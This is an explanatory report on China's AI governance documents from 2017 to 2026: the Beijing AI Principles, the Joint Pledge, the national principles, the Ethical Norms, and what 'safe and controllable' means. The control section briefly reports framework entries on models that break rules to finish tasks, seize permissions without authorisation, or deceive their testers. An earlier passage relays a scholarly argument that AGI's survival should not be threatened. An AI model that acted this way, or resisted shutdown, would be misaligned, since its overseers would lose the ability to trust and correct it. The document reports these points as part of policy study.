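# The Beijing AI Principles and the Chinese AI Governance Frameworks That Followed

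## Who writes China's AI governance documents and what force they have

The Beijing AI Principles are fifteen principles for the research, use and governance of artificial intelligence. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, released them on 25 May 2019 with the endorsement of universities, state research institutes and an industry alliance. Within four weeks, a second industry alliance published a draft pledge of self-discipline (the Joint Pledge), and an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight principles for the whole country (the National Governance Principles). White papers, ethical norms and safety frameworks followed, most recently version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026.

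Most of these texts are not binding, but some come from bodies that work closely with a regulator that punishes companies. Their weight therefore depends a good deal on who issued them and in what form.

### The 2017 plan that asked for norms

Official demand for such texts goes back to the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The State Council, roughly China's cabinet, issued this chiefly industrial plan on 20 July 2017. It wanted a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, according to the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a Stanford-hosted project that translates Chinese technology policy.

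It also set a smaller number of targets for AI rules, with the same three dates. By 2020 China was to have its first ethical norms, policies and regulations for AI "in some areas". By 2025 it was to have an initial body of AI law and ethics, and the ability to assess and control AI security. By 2030 it was to have a more comprehensive body of rules.

Further on, the State Council listed what it had in mind: research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing faults to the people responsible, a code of conduct for those who design AI products, technical standards, security testing, and self-discipline by industry. It also wanted AI to stay "secure and controllable", an early form of a phrase that runs through almost everything published since. (The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety from accidents and security against attack, so translators render the phrase as "safe and controllable"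 too.)

Most of the later documents address an item on that list. The expert committee covered ethics, an alliance covered self-discipline, and a standards committee covered security. As DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) points out, State Council plans typically set a general direction and leave ministries and local governments to work out the steps. That probably explains why several bodies produced overlapping texts in the spring of 2019, a year before the first deadline.

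### The issuers and whom they answer to

BAAI is a nonprofit institute with government founders. DigiChina says the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing municipal government set it up in November 2018, with backing from Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies including Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi. Beijing Daily instead names the city's science commission and Haidian District as the founders. On either account, BAAI depends on public sponsors, but it is not a government office and has no regulatory power. Zeng Yi, a Chinese Academy of Sciences professor who heads BAAI's centre for AI ethics and safety, led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles.

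The Ministry of Science and Technology answers to the State Council and deals mainly with research and development. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, credits it with a large part in the 2017 plan and in the ethical principles that followed, but notes that it had a smaller role once binding rules arrived. It did not co-sign the regulations on recommendation algorithms or on synthetic media. Its National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, whose director in 2020 was the Tsinghua professor Xue Lan, issues documents in its own name, including the National Governance Principles in 2019 and the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (the Ethical Norms) in 2021. "National" in these titles describes the committee's remit and does not indicate legal force.

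Two more bodies are tied to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which wrote the Joint Pledge, is a membership organisation of leading technology companies and research institutes, formed in 2017 under the ministry's leadership (DigiChina 2019). The ministry also supervises the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that Sheehan considers particularly influential because its engineers and policy analysts have worked closely on AI governance with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a more powerful body outside the ministry.

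The CAC is China's main regulator of the internet, data and AI. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces it to the Communist Party's propaganda system. It is officially one institution with two names. Under its state name it issues licenses, makes rules and imposes fines, and under its party name it is the office of a commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Since 2018 the State Council has listed it among the institutions directly under the party's Central Committee. The CAC therefore answers to the party leadership first, and unlike ordinary ministries, it publishes neither its budget nor its internal structure.

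National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes standards. China Media Project describes its job as turning cybersecurity policy from the top into something industry professionals can follow. TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, but *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) places it under the CAC. TC260 issues the AI Safety Governance Framework (the Safety Governance Framework), and the way version 3.0 was drafted supports that placement. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 prepared it under the CAC's guidance, with the CAC's own data and technology centre among the drafters.

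### What happens to someone who ignores each kind of document

The Beijing AI Principles and the National Governance Principles are statements of principles, which list values that developers and users ought to respect. Neither provides for penalties, a complaints procedure or an inspector. A company that disregards them risks only embarrassment unless its conduct also breaks a law.

A white paper is a research report, here usually from CAICT, that surveys a field and recommends a course of action. It is not binding, but it matters because some of its readers write rules.

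A guidance framework is more practical. It sorts risks into types and pairs them with safeguards. The main example is the Safety Governance Framework, which Sheehan and Singer compare to the voluntary risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Ignoring it carries no penalty in itself. But in a China Daily interview, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products. If a company skips the recommended safeguards, officials may therefore still assess its product against them later.

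A technical standard specifies how to build, test, label or connect a product. The code on a Chinese national standard shows its grade: GB for mandatory standards, GB/T for recommended ones and GB/Z for guidance documents. Companies may not sell products that fail a mandatory standard. They may depart from the other two grades, at some commercial risk. In 2026, for instance, the authorities approved eight GB/Z documents on how AI agents identify and communicate with one another (Ma, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*). A developer can lawfully ignore all eight, though its agents may then fail to work with other companies' agents. Voluntary standards also carry more weight when a binding rule covers the same subject. For example, TC260's standard on cleaning training data, which includes removing sensitive political content, shows companies how to meet the CAC's rules on generative AI.

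Only laws and regulations are binding in their own right. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, passes laws, the State Council issues administrative regulations, and ministries and the CAC issue departmental rules. For example, the CAC's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms require providers whose algorithms can sway public opinion to file details in a government registry and assess their own security. Penalties under Chinese administrative law include fines, loss of licences and closure. The CAC, which also writes the AI rules, imposed heavy penalties in a data case against the ride-hailing company DiDi. It had DiDi's apps pulled from Chinese app stores in 2021 and fined the company US$1.2 billion a year later for breaking cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. It withheld the full decision on national security grounds.

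Official "opinions" and "notices" are not legally enforceable when administrative agencies issue them, according to DigiChina, although they sound like orders and companies read them closely. The 2021 Guiding Opinions on algorithms, for example, are not a regulation, even though nine party and state bodies signed them. DigiChina also questions the status of the CAC's own rules, because recent legislation refers to "CAC provisions" instead of using the usual term for departmental rules. This distinction probably makes little practical difference to a company facing a fine.

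China has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would start preparing one. Its legislative plan for 2026 still called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to the policy note *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

### Two technical terms

An AI agent plans and carries out tasks with software tools, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. In May 2026, the CAC and two other bodies issued guidelines that define agents by their capacity for "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution" (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). An agent can place an order, make a payment, delete files or email a customer, so a mistake has consequences outside the conversation.

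Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. Users can remove or weaken the model's safety mechanisms, and the developer cannot repair every copy already downloaded. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists both problems. They also concern BAAI, which had released about 200 models by 2025, with more than 600 million downloads by its own count, China Daily reported.

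### Numbers, dates and names that are easy to confuse

Secondary accounts often confuse the texts of 2019. There are fifteen Beijing AI Principles, with seven on research and development, three on use and five on governance, and eight National Governance Principles. The Beijing text came out just over three weeks before the national one, so it cannot be a local version of it. English-language publication dates add to the confusion. The Joint Pledge came out in draft on 31 May, but New America's *Translation* (2019) appeared on 17 June, the same day the expert committee issued the National Governance Principles.

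The two industry alliances have nearly the same name. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance (AITISA) endorsed the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, according to their release note. AIIA wrote the Joint Pledge. Early press coverage blurred the difference. China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) mentioned only "an AI industrial league" with Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among its members, which could describe either alliance.

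### Main documents, 2017 to September 2026

| Date | Document | Issuer | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council | Government plan |
| 25 May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | BAAI | Principles |
| 31 May 2019 | Joint Pledge (draft) | AIIA | Voluntary pledge |
| 17 June 2019 | National Governance Principles | Expert committee under the science ministry | Principles |
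| July 2021 | White Paper on Trustworthy AI | CAICT, with a company research institute | White paper |
| 17 September 2021 | Guiding Opinions on algorithms | CAC and eight other bodies | Policy guidance |
| 25 September 2021 | Ethical Norms | Expert committee under the science ministry | Principles |
| 31 December 2021 | Provisions on recommendation algorithms | CAC and three other bodies | Binding |
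| 20 March 2022 | Opinions on the ethics of science and technology | Party Central Committee and State Council | Policy guidance |
| 25 November 2022 | Provisions on "deep synthesis" (synthetic media) | CAC and two ministries | Binding |
| July 2023 | Interim Measures on generative AI services | CAC and other bodies | Binding |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese government | Diplomatic statement |
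| 9 September 2024 | Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260 | Guidance framework |
| January 2025 | AI Safety Standards System 1.0 (draft) | TC260 | Plan for standards |
| 15 September 2025 | Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | TC260 | Guidance framework |
| 8 May 2026 | Implementation Opinions on AI agents | CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry | Policy guidance |
| 14 September 2026 | Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260 | Guidance framework |

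## The three sets of principles published in 2019

Each of the three texts is a few pages long, and all of them say that AI should be fair, respect privacy and stay controllable. They differ mostly in short phrases, such as a demand that people be able to take over a system, or a single mention of superintelligence.

### The Beijing AI Principles

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* group fifteen points under research and development, use, and governance. Their stated aim is "beneficial AI for mankind and nature".

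Seven of the principles cover research and development. AI should advance civilisation and benefit both people and the environment ("Do Good"). It should serve humanity, conform to human values and respect privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights ("For Humanity"). Developers should consider the ethical, legal and social effects of their products and take concrete steps against the risks ("Be Responsible"). They should make systems more robust, reliable and controllable to protect the data, the system and its surroundings ("Control Risks"). They should design systems to be as fair as possible and easier to explain, predict, trace and audit ("Be Ethical"). They should try to benefit as many people as possible, especially those they might easily overlook ("Be Diverse and Inclusive"), and build open platforms so that nobody monopolises data ("Open and Share").

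Users should have enough knowledge to run a system as its designers intended and to avoid misusing it ("Use Wisely and Properly"). People whom a system affects should give informed consent and be able to withdraw their data or leave the service if something unexpected happens ("Informed-consent"). They should also receive training that covers psychological and emotional adjustment as well as technical skills ("Education and Training").

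The five governance principles are the most distinctive part. "Optimizing Employment" urges caution about applications that could have a huge effect on jobs and encourages new forms of work that draw on human strengths. "Adaptation and Moderation" calls for revising the rules as AI develops, without hindering its proper use. "Subdivision and Implementation" calls for detailed guidelines for each field, in effect conceding that fifteen general principles were not enough. "Harmony and Cooperation" covers work across disciplines, sectors and borders, partly to avoid a "malicious AI race" and to handle the effects of AI with a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis".

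The last principle, "Long-term Planning", encourages continuous research on the risks of augmented intelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. The drafters did not define these terms in 2019, but two of them and a colleague later did. *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (Zeng, Lu and Sun, 2023) describes AGI as AI that reaches the human level in every cognitive ability, and superintelligence as AI that surpasses it. Augmented intelligence extends human abilities with technology such as brain-computer interfaces.

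The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) were launched on 25 May, and China Daily reported the launch the next day. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019) and the German journal that reprinted the principles both give 28 May as the release date, which is too late.

### The Joint Pledge

AIIA, the industry alliance linked to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, wrote its eighteen articles as commitments by the companies, universities and institutes that would sign them. According to New America's translation, signatories would put people at the centre of AI development, improve well-being, ensure fairness and avoid harm. Under the first article, they would also prevent AI from "weakening and replacing humanity's position".

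Articles 5 to 9 are more technical. Signatories would assess the security and risks of their systems and make sure people could supervise them and promptly take control. They would be able to describe, monitor and reproduce how a system reached its decisions. They would collect personal information only where lawful, legitimate and necessary, with extra protection for minors. They would specify who is responsible at each stage, from research to operation, so that anyone harmed could quickly find the responsible party. AIIA also suggested using insurance to spread the cost of such harm. Signatories would also recruit diverse development teams, use comprehensive training data and keep testing their algorithms for discrimination by race, gender, nationality, age or religious belief.

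Under the next five articles, signatories would conduct ethical reviews, build up industry supervision, and help write standards that make principles such as controllability measurable. They would also share open-source tools, educate the public, retrain people whose jobs AI had replaced, and keep studying the risks. The last four articles commit signatories to obeying the law, invite society to supervise them, allow other bodies to write rules for particular industries, and make AIIA responsible for revising and interpreting the text.

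AIIA took comments until 30 June 2019, and there is no sign that it ever finalised the draft. New America could not tell at the time whether all the members would sign. Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, compared the three texts for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, and still discussed what would follow if the pledge "materialises". Arcesati (2021), in *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests*, a study of Chinese AI ethics for the Berlin institute MERICS, called the pledge an industry commitment to self-regulation but described a consultation and no signing.

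The alliance did collect signatures for a different text five years later. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories. When CAICT and its partners expanded those commitments in July 2025, the announcement on the Chinese security site Secrss (2025) traced them to December 2024 and did not mention 2019. No company appears to have bound itself to the Joint Pledge, so it is best read as evidence of what the alliance's drafters wanted.

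### The National Governance Principles

The expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology subtitled its eight principles "Develop Responsible Artificial Intelligence". "Harmony and friendliness" means that AI development should start from the common well-being of humanity and promote "human-machine harmony", while safeguarding "societal security" and respecting human rights. "Fairness and justice" means removing bias at every step from data collection to application. "Inclusivity and sharing", the broadest principle, covers protecting the environment, narrowing regional gaps, helping disadvantaged people and preventing data monopolies.

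Under the fourth principle, on privacy, individuals have a right to know and a right to choose, and there should be limits on how organisations collect, store, process and use personal information. Under the fifth, "Secure/safe and controllable", developers should make systems steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable. Under "Shared responsibility", developers, users and beneficiaries should each know their responsibilities, and people should be told about possible risks. "Open collaboration" includes work towards an international governance framework, "with full respect for each country's principles and practices". The eighth principle, "Agile governance", means finding and resolving risks as AI develops, including the future risks of "increasingly advanced AI".

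These quotations come from the translation New America published. The committee's official English version, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), has a softer second principle, under which developers should eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". It also uses "social security" instead of "societal security", which an English reader could mistake for welfare payments. Arcesati takes the term to mean stability, with collective well-being, as the Communist Party defines it, taking priority over individual freedom.

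The final sentence varies most across versions. In New America's translation, AI should always develop in a direction "beneficial to society"; in the official translation, it should be "beneficial for human society". The committee's Chinese original has 有利于人类, "beneficial to humanity" (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, 2019). The Beijing AI Principles had ended with "society and nature".

### Where the texts differ

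| Topic | Beijing AI Principles | Joint Pledge (draft) | National Governance Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Developers keep improving controllability | People can supervise a system and promptly take it over | Developers keep improving controllability and gradually open systems to audit and supervision |
| Rights and privacy | Privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights; informed consent; ways to withdraw data | Freedom and dignity; limits on data collection; extra protection for minors | Human rights alongside "societal security"; rights to know and to choose; ways to withdraw consent |
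| Fairness | Systems "as fair as possible"; attention to overlooked groups | Continual testing for discrimination, with protected groups named | Removal of bias from data collection through to application |
| Avoiding a race | Cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race" | No mention of a race; cross-border cooperation | No mention of a race; international dialogue |
| Very advanced AI | Research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence | Research on AI risks in general | Research on the risks of "increasingly advanced AI" |
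| Means of enforcement | None; calls for more detailed guidelines | Ethical reviews, industry supervision and public scrutiny; no penalties | An accountability mechanism, not yet designed; no penalties |

On human control, the Joint Pledge is the most concrete. An inspector could check whether an operator is able to take over a running system. It is much harder to check whether a developer has "continuously improved" controllability, because neither BAAI nor the national committee set a level that would be good enough. AIIA was also alone in naming the danger, "loss of system control". (The next section takes up what Chinese authors mean by "safe and controllable".)

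The Beijing AI Principles went furthest on very advanced AI. The committee's phrase could include AGI or mean only slightly better face recognition. No member seems to have explained the choice in public. A government committee may have found "superintelligence" too speculative, but that is a guess. OpenAI had devoted its entire charter to AGI in April 2018, so Gal overstates the case in calling the Beijing text's long-term outlook unique among global principles.

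OpenAI had also warned there of a competitive race that left no time for safety precautions. The Beijing AI Principles do not explain what would make a race "malicious". They mention it next to cooperation and the sharing of governance experience, so the concern was probably similar, that rivals would skip precautions to get ahead. The national committee's principles do not mention a race. They call for international cooperation that does not interfere with each country's own practices.

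None of the three sets of principles provided for penalties, but Gal considers AIIA's article on self-governance unique, in China and abroad, because it combines ethical reviews with industry supervision. The article would have gone beyond a list of values if companies had signed. In the National Governance Principles, the committee left it to others to establish an accountability mechanism. A television report by Liu (2019) for the state broadcaster CGTN called these principles "the basis for future legislation", but the committee did not promise a law in the text.

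### Harmony, optimizing symbiosis and human-centred AI

The Beijing and national texts both use the word "harmony" without defining it. Zeng Yi, the lead drafter of the Beijing text, has given the fullest explanations. Gal reports that Zeng calls the principle of harmony in Chinese philosophy, by which all forms of life evolve together instead of competing, "optimizing symbiosis". Zeng applies this especially to people and machines.

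Zeng (2020) traced the idea to Confucian thought of about 500 BCE in *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, his slides for a talk to the German Ethics Council. He moved from harmony within the self, the family and government to harmony among races and countries, and finally to harmony between humans and AI. Confucian harmony does not require everyone to be the same, or as Zeng put it, "Be in Harmony, yet be different!" It is usually compared to music, in which different instruments keep their own parts and none drowns out the rest. Zeng does not regard the idea as exclusively Chinese, and points to related concepts in Japanese, South Korean and African philosophy (Zeng, 2021).

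"Harmony" covers several relationships in the 2019 texts and the statements around them. In the Beijing principle "Harmony and Cooperation", it mostly concerns cooperation between institutions and countries. The national committee wrote of harmony between humans and machines. At the national launch, Zeng said that many companies were developing human-centric AI, whereas China hoped to encourage harmony between people and the natural world (Liu, 2019, *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*).

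Human-centred AI, the approach Zeng was distancing himself from, starts from human interests. On this view, AI is a tool, people decide what it is for, and it is good to the extent that it serves them. Someone who aims at harmony considers the relationship between people and the other parties, and treats some of those parties as more than a means to human ends. Zeng's slides accordingly distinguish between AI as a tool, as a partner, and as a competitor or enemy.

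The Chinese texts also contain human-centered language, so the contrast between China and the West is not clean. AIIA committed its signatories to "human-centeredness" in the first article of the Joint Pledge. The Beijing AI Principles call for AI to serve "the overall interests of mankind", and the national committee began its paragraph on harmony with human well-being. Zeng's own classification is also mixed. On a slide that ranges from "human centric" to "ecology/cosmos centric" views, he listed both Chinese texts under "AI for Sustainable Development", together with efforts from the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere. He gave a separate entry to "Harmonious AI", an earlier set of principles whose drafting he had led.

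Arcesati offers a darker reading of human-machine harmony. The State Council's 2017 plan called for stronger "public opinion guidance", and she tentatively suggests that harmony, read alongside it, may mean preparing society for more monitoring and data-driven government. She bases this on reading two official documents together. Zeng's explanations do not support her interpretation, but they also do not establish what officials meant by the word, which they could use for their own purposes.

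### A test case: water in a dry year

The distinction matters when the interests of people and nature conflict. Suppose a river authority uses an AI system to decide when to release water from a reservoir during a drought. If farms get all the water, the harvest is saved, but a wetland downstream dries out and a colony of rare cranes fails to breed. Nobody fishes in the wetland, visits it or drinks from it.

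A strictly human-centred designer would program the system to save the harvest. The cranes would count only if people stood to lose something without them. AIIA's Joint Pledge leads to the same result, because it refers to harm to people, society and the public but never mentions nature.

The National Governance Principles would require a little more of the designer. The committee asked for "environmental friendliness and resource conservation", so the system should waste as little water as possible, which might save the authority enough water to keep part of the wetland alive. If a conflict remained, the farms would probably take priority, since the committee made the well-being of humanity the starting point and the benefit of humanity the final test.

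The Beijing AI Principles strengthen the case for protecting the cranes. They call for AI to enhance "the well-being of society and ecology", so the loss of the colony counts as a harm even if no one would miss it. But AI should also serve the overall interests of humanity, and the principles include no rule for ranking the two. Harmony requires a designer to weigh the cranes' interests, but the designer could cite the principles in defence of either saving the harvest or splitting the water.

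Zeng's later work is more definite. He was the lead author of the *Principles on Artificial Intelligence for Biodiversity Conservation* (2022), which call for AI development to move "away from anthropocentrism towards a more ecocentric approach". They would require the river authority to assess and publish the expected damage, and to avoid destroying the habitat. But they oppose only "unnecessary harm", so a famine might still justify drying out the wetland.

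Zeng's view of machines has since moved further. Zeng, Lu and Sun expect AGI and superintelligence to be alive, and argue that people should not threaten the survival of these systems as a group, even for humanity's overall benefit, unless human existence is at extreme risk. Someone drafting human-centred principles could hardly accept that. Nothing similar appears in the 2019 texts, and it would be a mistake to read this view into them.

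### How far the national text builds on the Beijing one

The National Governance Principles came out after the Beijing AI Principles. Zeng led the drafting of the Beijing principles and also contributed to the national ones. *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019) quotes him speaking as a committee member on the day of the national launch about "the principles we issued today". His biography in his 2023 paper with Lu and Sun also says he contributed to the national text as a member of the expert group.

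There is no record of how much of the national text Zeng wrote. Arcesati counts seven committee members, including executives from the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii. This evidence doesn't establish that the national document is Zeng's work or an official edition of the Beijing principles.

Gal finds "considerable similarity" between the national text and the two earlier ones, and they do share many themes, including fairness, privacy, the withdrawal of consent, cooperation across disciplines, and governance that adapts as the technology changes. But by then similar themes had appeared in principles all over the world. The Beijing drafters and the national committee also both warned against data and platform monopolies and wanted their principles to apply throughout the life cycle of AI. These more specific overlaps are still weak evidence of Zeng's influence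 on the national text, because AIIA's Joint Pledge, which nobody credits to Zeng, makes the same two points.

The best evidence of a direct link between the two texts is how they end. The Beijing drafters asked for continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, to ensure that AI "will always be beneficial to society and nature". The committee asked for continuous research on the potential risks of more advanced AI, to ensure that it always develops to humanity's benefit. The two sentences make the same points in the same order, and AIIA's text has no equivalent. It is reasonable to infer that one text influenced the other here, or that Zeng supplied both sentences.

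If the committee did work from the Beijing text, it dropped the principle on employment as well as the mentions of the race, AGI and the benefit to nature. It added "societal security" and respect for each country's own practices, both concerns of a national government.

Four days before the national text appeared, TechNode called the Beijing principles a step towards an official Chinese position and said the science ministry had "very likely" approved them. The first claim was a good forecast, but that does not show that the ministry planned the Beijing text as a trial run. Arcesati writes only that the Beijing text "preceded" the national one.

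The two texts may not have been drafted in the order they were published. The ministry's committee had existed since February 2019, three months before the Beijing launch, so its members could have been drafting their own text while BAAI was consulting universities and companies. Ideas could have travelled in either direction. Both texts could also have drawn on the same existing principles, because Zeng had started a project, Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles, that collected them from around the world.

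## What "safe and controllable" means

"Safe and controllable" translates 安全可控 (*anquan kekong*). *Kekong* means "can be controlled" but doesn't specify by whom. A user, a developer, a regulator and a minister worried about foreign suppliers can therefore all demand AI that is *anquan kekong* and want different things.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out. A Chinese official can therefore write about *anquan* without specifying whether the danger is a faulty algorithm or a hacker, but an English translator has to choose between the two words.

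The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019) includes both meanings, translating the name of the fifth National Governance Principle as "Secure/safe and controllable". Most other translators choose one word, and not always the same one. The journalist Eudora Wang, reporting on the principles in 2019, wrote of "safe, controllable, and responsible use" in one paragraph and "security and controllability" in the next, so an English reader could easily take these for separate ideas. The English edition of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) translates *anquan* as "safety" in its title and as "security" on its first page, where it calls for "equal emphasis on development and security".

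Translating 安全 as "security" can mislead English readers. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official English version of his speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping asks how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions. Xinhua's commentary on the speech, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), lists bias, "information cocoons" and the abuse of personal data among the dangers of algorithms in public decision-making, whereas "security" in English suggests protection from hackers. *Xi Offers Four Observations on AI Development, Governance* (Qi, 2026) also uses "secure and controllable" for Xi's second point, which was largely about keeping AI under human control.

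CAICT's white paper on AI security, excerpted in DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019), uses the word *anquan* broadly. It counts flawed algorithms, leaked data, mass unemployment and threats to the political system as *anquan* risks. It also covers ways of using AI to make the country more secure, such as intrusion detection, censorship and the monitoring of public opinion. A Chinese report on "AI *anquan*" may therefore be partly about how the police can use AI.

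### A phrase from computer procurement

"Safe and controllable" was a demand on computers and software before the drafters of China's AI frameworks adopted the term, and foreign suppliers were suspicious of it. The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017) reported that many foreign companies, governments and trade associations believed China was trying to shut them out of its market. The "guardian warriors" were US firms whose products were deeply embedded in China's networks. In testimony to a US congressional commission, the China scholar Graham Webster said Chinese analysts and officials had described "secure and controllable" systems as the alternative to these firms.

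The official criteria were partly vague. Under a 2017 draft on cybersecurity reviews, a "secure and controllable" product had to guard against possible harm to national security and the public interest. Luo wrote in *Cybersecurity Review Takes Shape in China* that such terms "leave ample room for interpretation". A 2018 national standard, *信息安全技术 信息技术产品安全可控评价指标*, made the phrase more measurable. It has separate parts for general-purpose computers and office suites, with indicators of how far a product is safe and controllable. The part on computers took effect on 1 April 2019, less than eight weeks before BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles.

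When the expert committee under the science ministry named a principle 安全可控 that June, it was therefore borrowing a phrase that many readers associated with foreign technology. The committee used it instead to mean transparency, reliability and resistance to tampering, and did not explain the change.

### Four meanings of "controllable"

A system can be controllable because its operators can predict what it will do and so rarely need to intervene. In the Joint Pledge, AIIA asked for "explainability, predictability, traceability, and verifiability", but listed them under transparency rather than control (DigiChina's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline ‘Joint Pledge’* (2019)). Later drafters linked predictability and control more closely. Version 3.0 of TC260's Safety Governance Framework has an entry for behaviour that "deviates from expectations" (行为偏离预期), which covers models that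 break rules to finish a task, acquire system permissions without authorisation or deceive the people testing them.

Controllability can also mean that a person can interrupt or override the system, however it behaves. AIIA's demand for prompt human takeover reflects this meaning, as do the May 2026 guidelines on AI agents. Under those guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions (The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026)). In version 3.0, TC260 lists "controllability" (可控性) and "interruptibility" (可中断性) side by side, which suggests that it expects control to include more than an off switch.

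In other passages, the state does the controlling. The National Governance Principles call for "supervisability" without naming a supervisor. CAICT's white paper was more explicit, calling for better government supervision to keep the effects of new technology "within the controllable range". TC260 combines the two kinds of control in a single sentence, which proposes building up laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". The sentence doesn't specify which humans, but the means it lists are mostly used by governments.

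Finally, a country may want control over its supply of chips and software. CAICT complained that China's AI industry was strong in applications and weak in foundations. It called for national research projects on the "secure and controllable development" of sensors, chips and basic algorithms, to end what it called a "stranglehold". A related slogan, 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*), expresses this aim more directly. *Zizhu* means independent or autonomous, and here it describes China, not the machine. Some writers keep the aims separate. *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究* (Liu, Yang and Gao, 2021), on ethics supervision, was written for a journal theme whose heading lists AI *anquan* alongside *zizhu kekong*. But readers cannot rely on this distinction, since CAICT wrote "secure and controllable" where *zizhu kekong* would have been clearer.

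Officials who want state supervision often also want independence from foreign suppliers. Decoding China's *Data security* describes this combination in Chinese data law, which pairs strict government oversight with less reliance on foreign technology. But a system can meet one aim without the other. For example, a regulator may have full access to a system that runs on American chips, or may have no access to a Chinese model running on someone's laptop.

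### The Ethical Norms of September 2021

The expert committee returned to the subject of control on 25 September 2021, when it issued the Ethical Norms to carry out the State Council's 2017 plan and spell out its own 2019 principles. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* called the norms China's first ethical guidelines for AI, which is true only if the 2019 principles do not count. In that case, the committee missed the State Council's 2020 deadline by almost nine months.

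The Ethical Norms have 25 articles in six chapters (China's Ministry of Science and Technology, 2021, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布*).

| Chapter | Articles | Activities it covers | Examples of what the committee asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General provisions | 1–4 | All AI activities | Six basic requirements |
| Management | 5–9 | Strategy, policy, regulation, standards, funding, supervision | Monitor risks; do not abuse official power |
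| Research and development | 10–13 | Research, engineering, product development | Improve data quality; test for bias; refuse unethical projects |
| Supply | 14–17 | Production, operation, sales | Tell users that a product contains AI; prepare for emergencies |
| Use | 18–22 | Purchasing, consumption, operation | Learn a product's limits; report security flaws |
| Implementation | 23–25 | The norms themselves | Write more detailed norms for particular organisations |

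The committee addressed the norms to individuals, companies and "other related institutions", so almost everyone who deals with AI has some duty under them, including a person who uses a chatbot at home. Officials have duties too. Under Article 7, those who manage AI should define the limits of their authority, respect people's privacy, freedom and dignity, and not use their power to infringe anyone's lawful rights. The National Governance Principles contained nothing comparable.

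The six basic requirements are to improve human well-being, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, ensure controllability and trustworthiness, strengthen responsibility, and raise ethical literacy. Under these requirements, suppliers should offer vulnerable people alternatives where necessary. Humans always bear the final responsibility, so a company cannot blame its model. People should neither underestimate nor exaggerate ethical risks. The public interest comes first, which matters for the rights discussed below.

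Article 14 forbids companies from using data or platform monopolies to disrupt competition. The South China Morning Post connected the norms with the government's campaign at the time to rein in large technology companies. Article 14 fits that reading, but the articles on research and use have little to do with the campaign.

The norms took effect on the day of publication, under article 25. AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) labels them as proposed and "not yet enacted", which could make a reader think they are still a draft. They are final, though not binding, and CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, includes a note that the committee specified no means of enforcement and no punishment.

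### The right to halt a system

The fourth part of article 3 covers "controllability and trustworthiness" (可控可信). It gives humans full power to make their own decisions. They have the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, and may at any time withdraw from an interaction with AI or halt an AI system. The clause also requires that AI always remain under human control.

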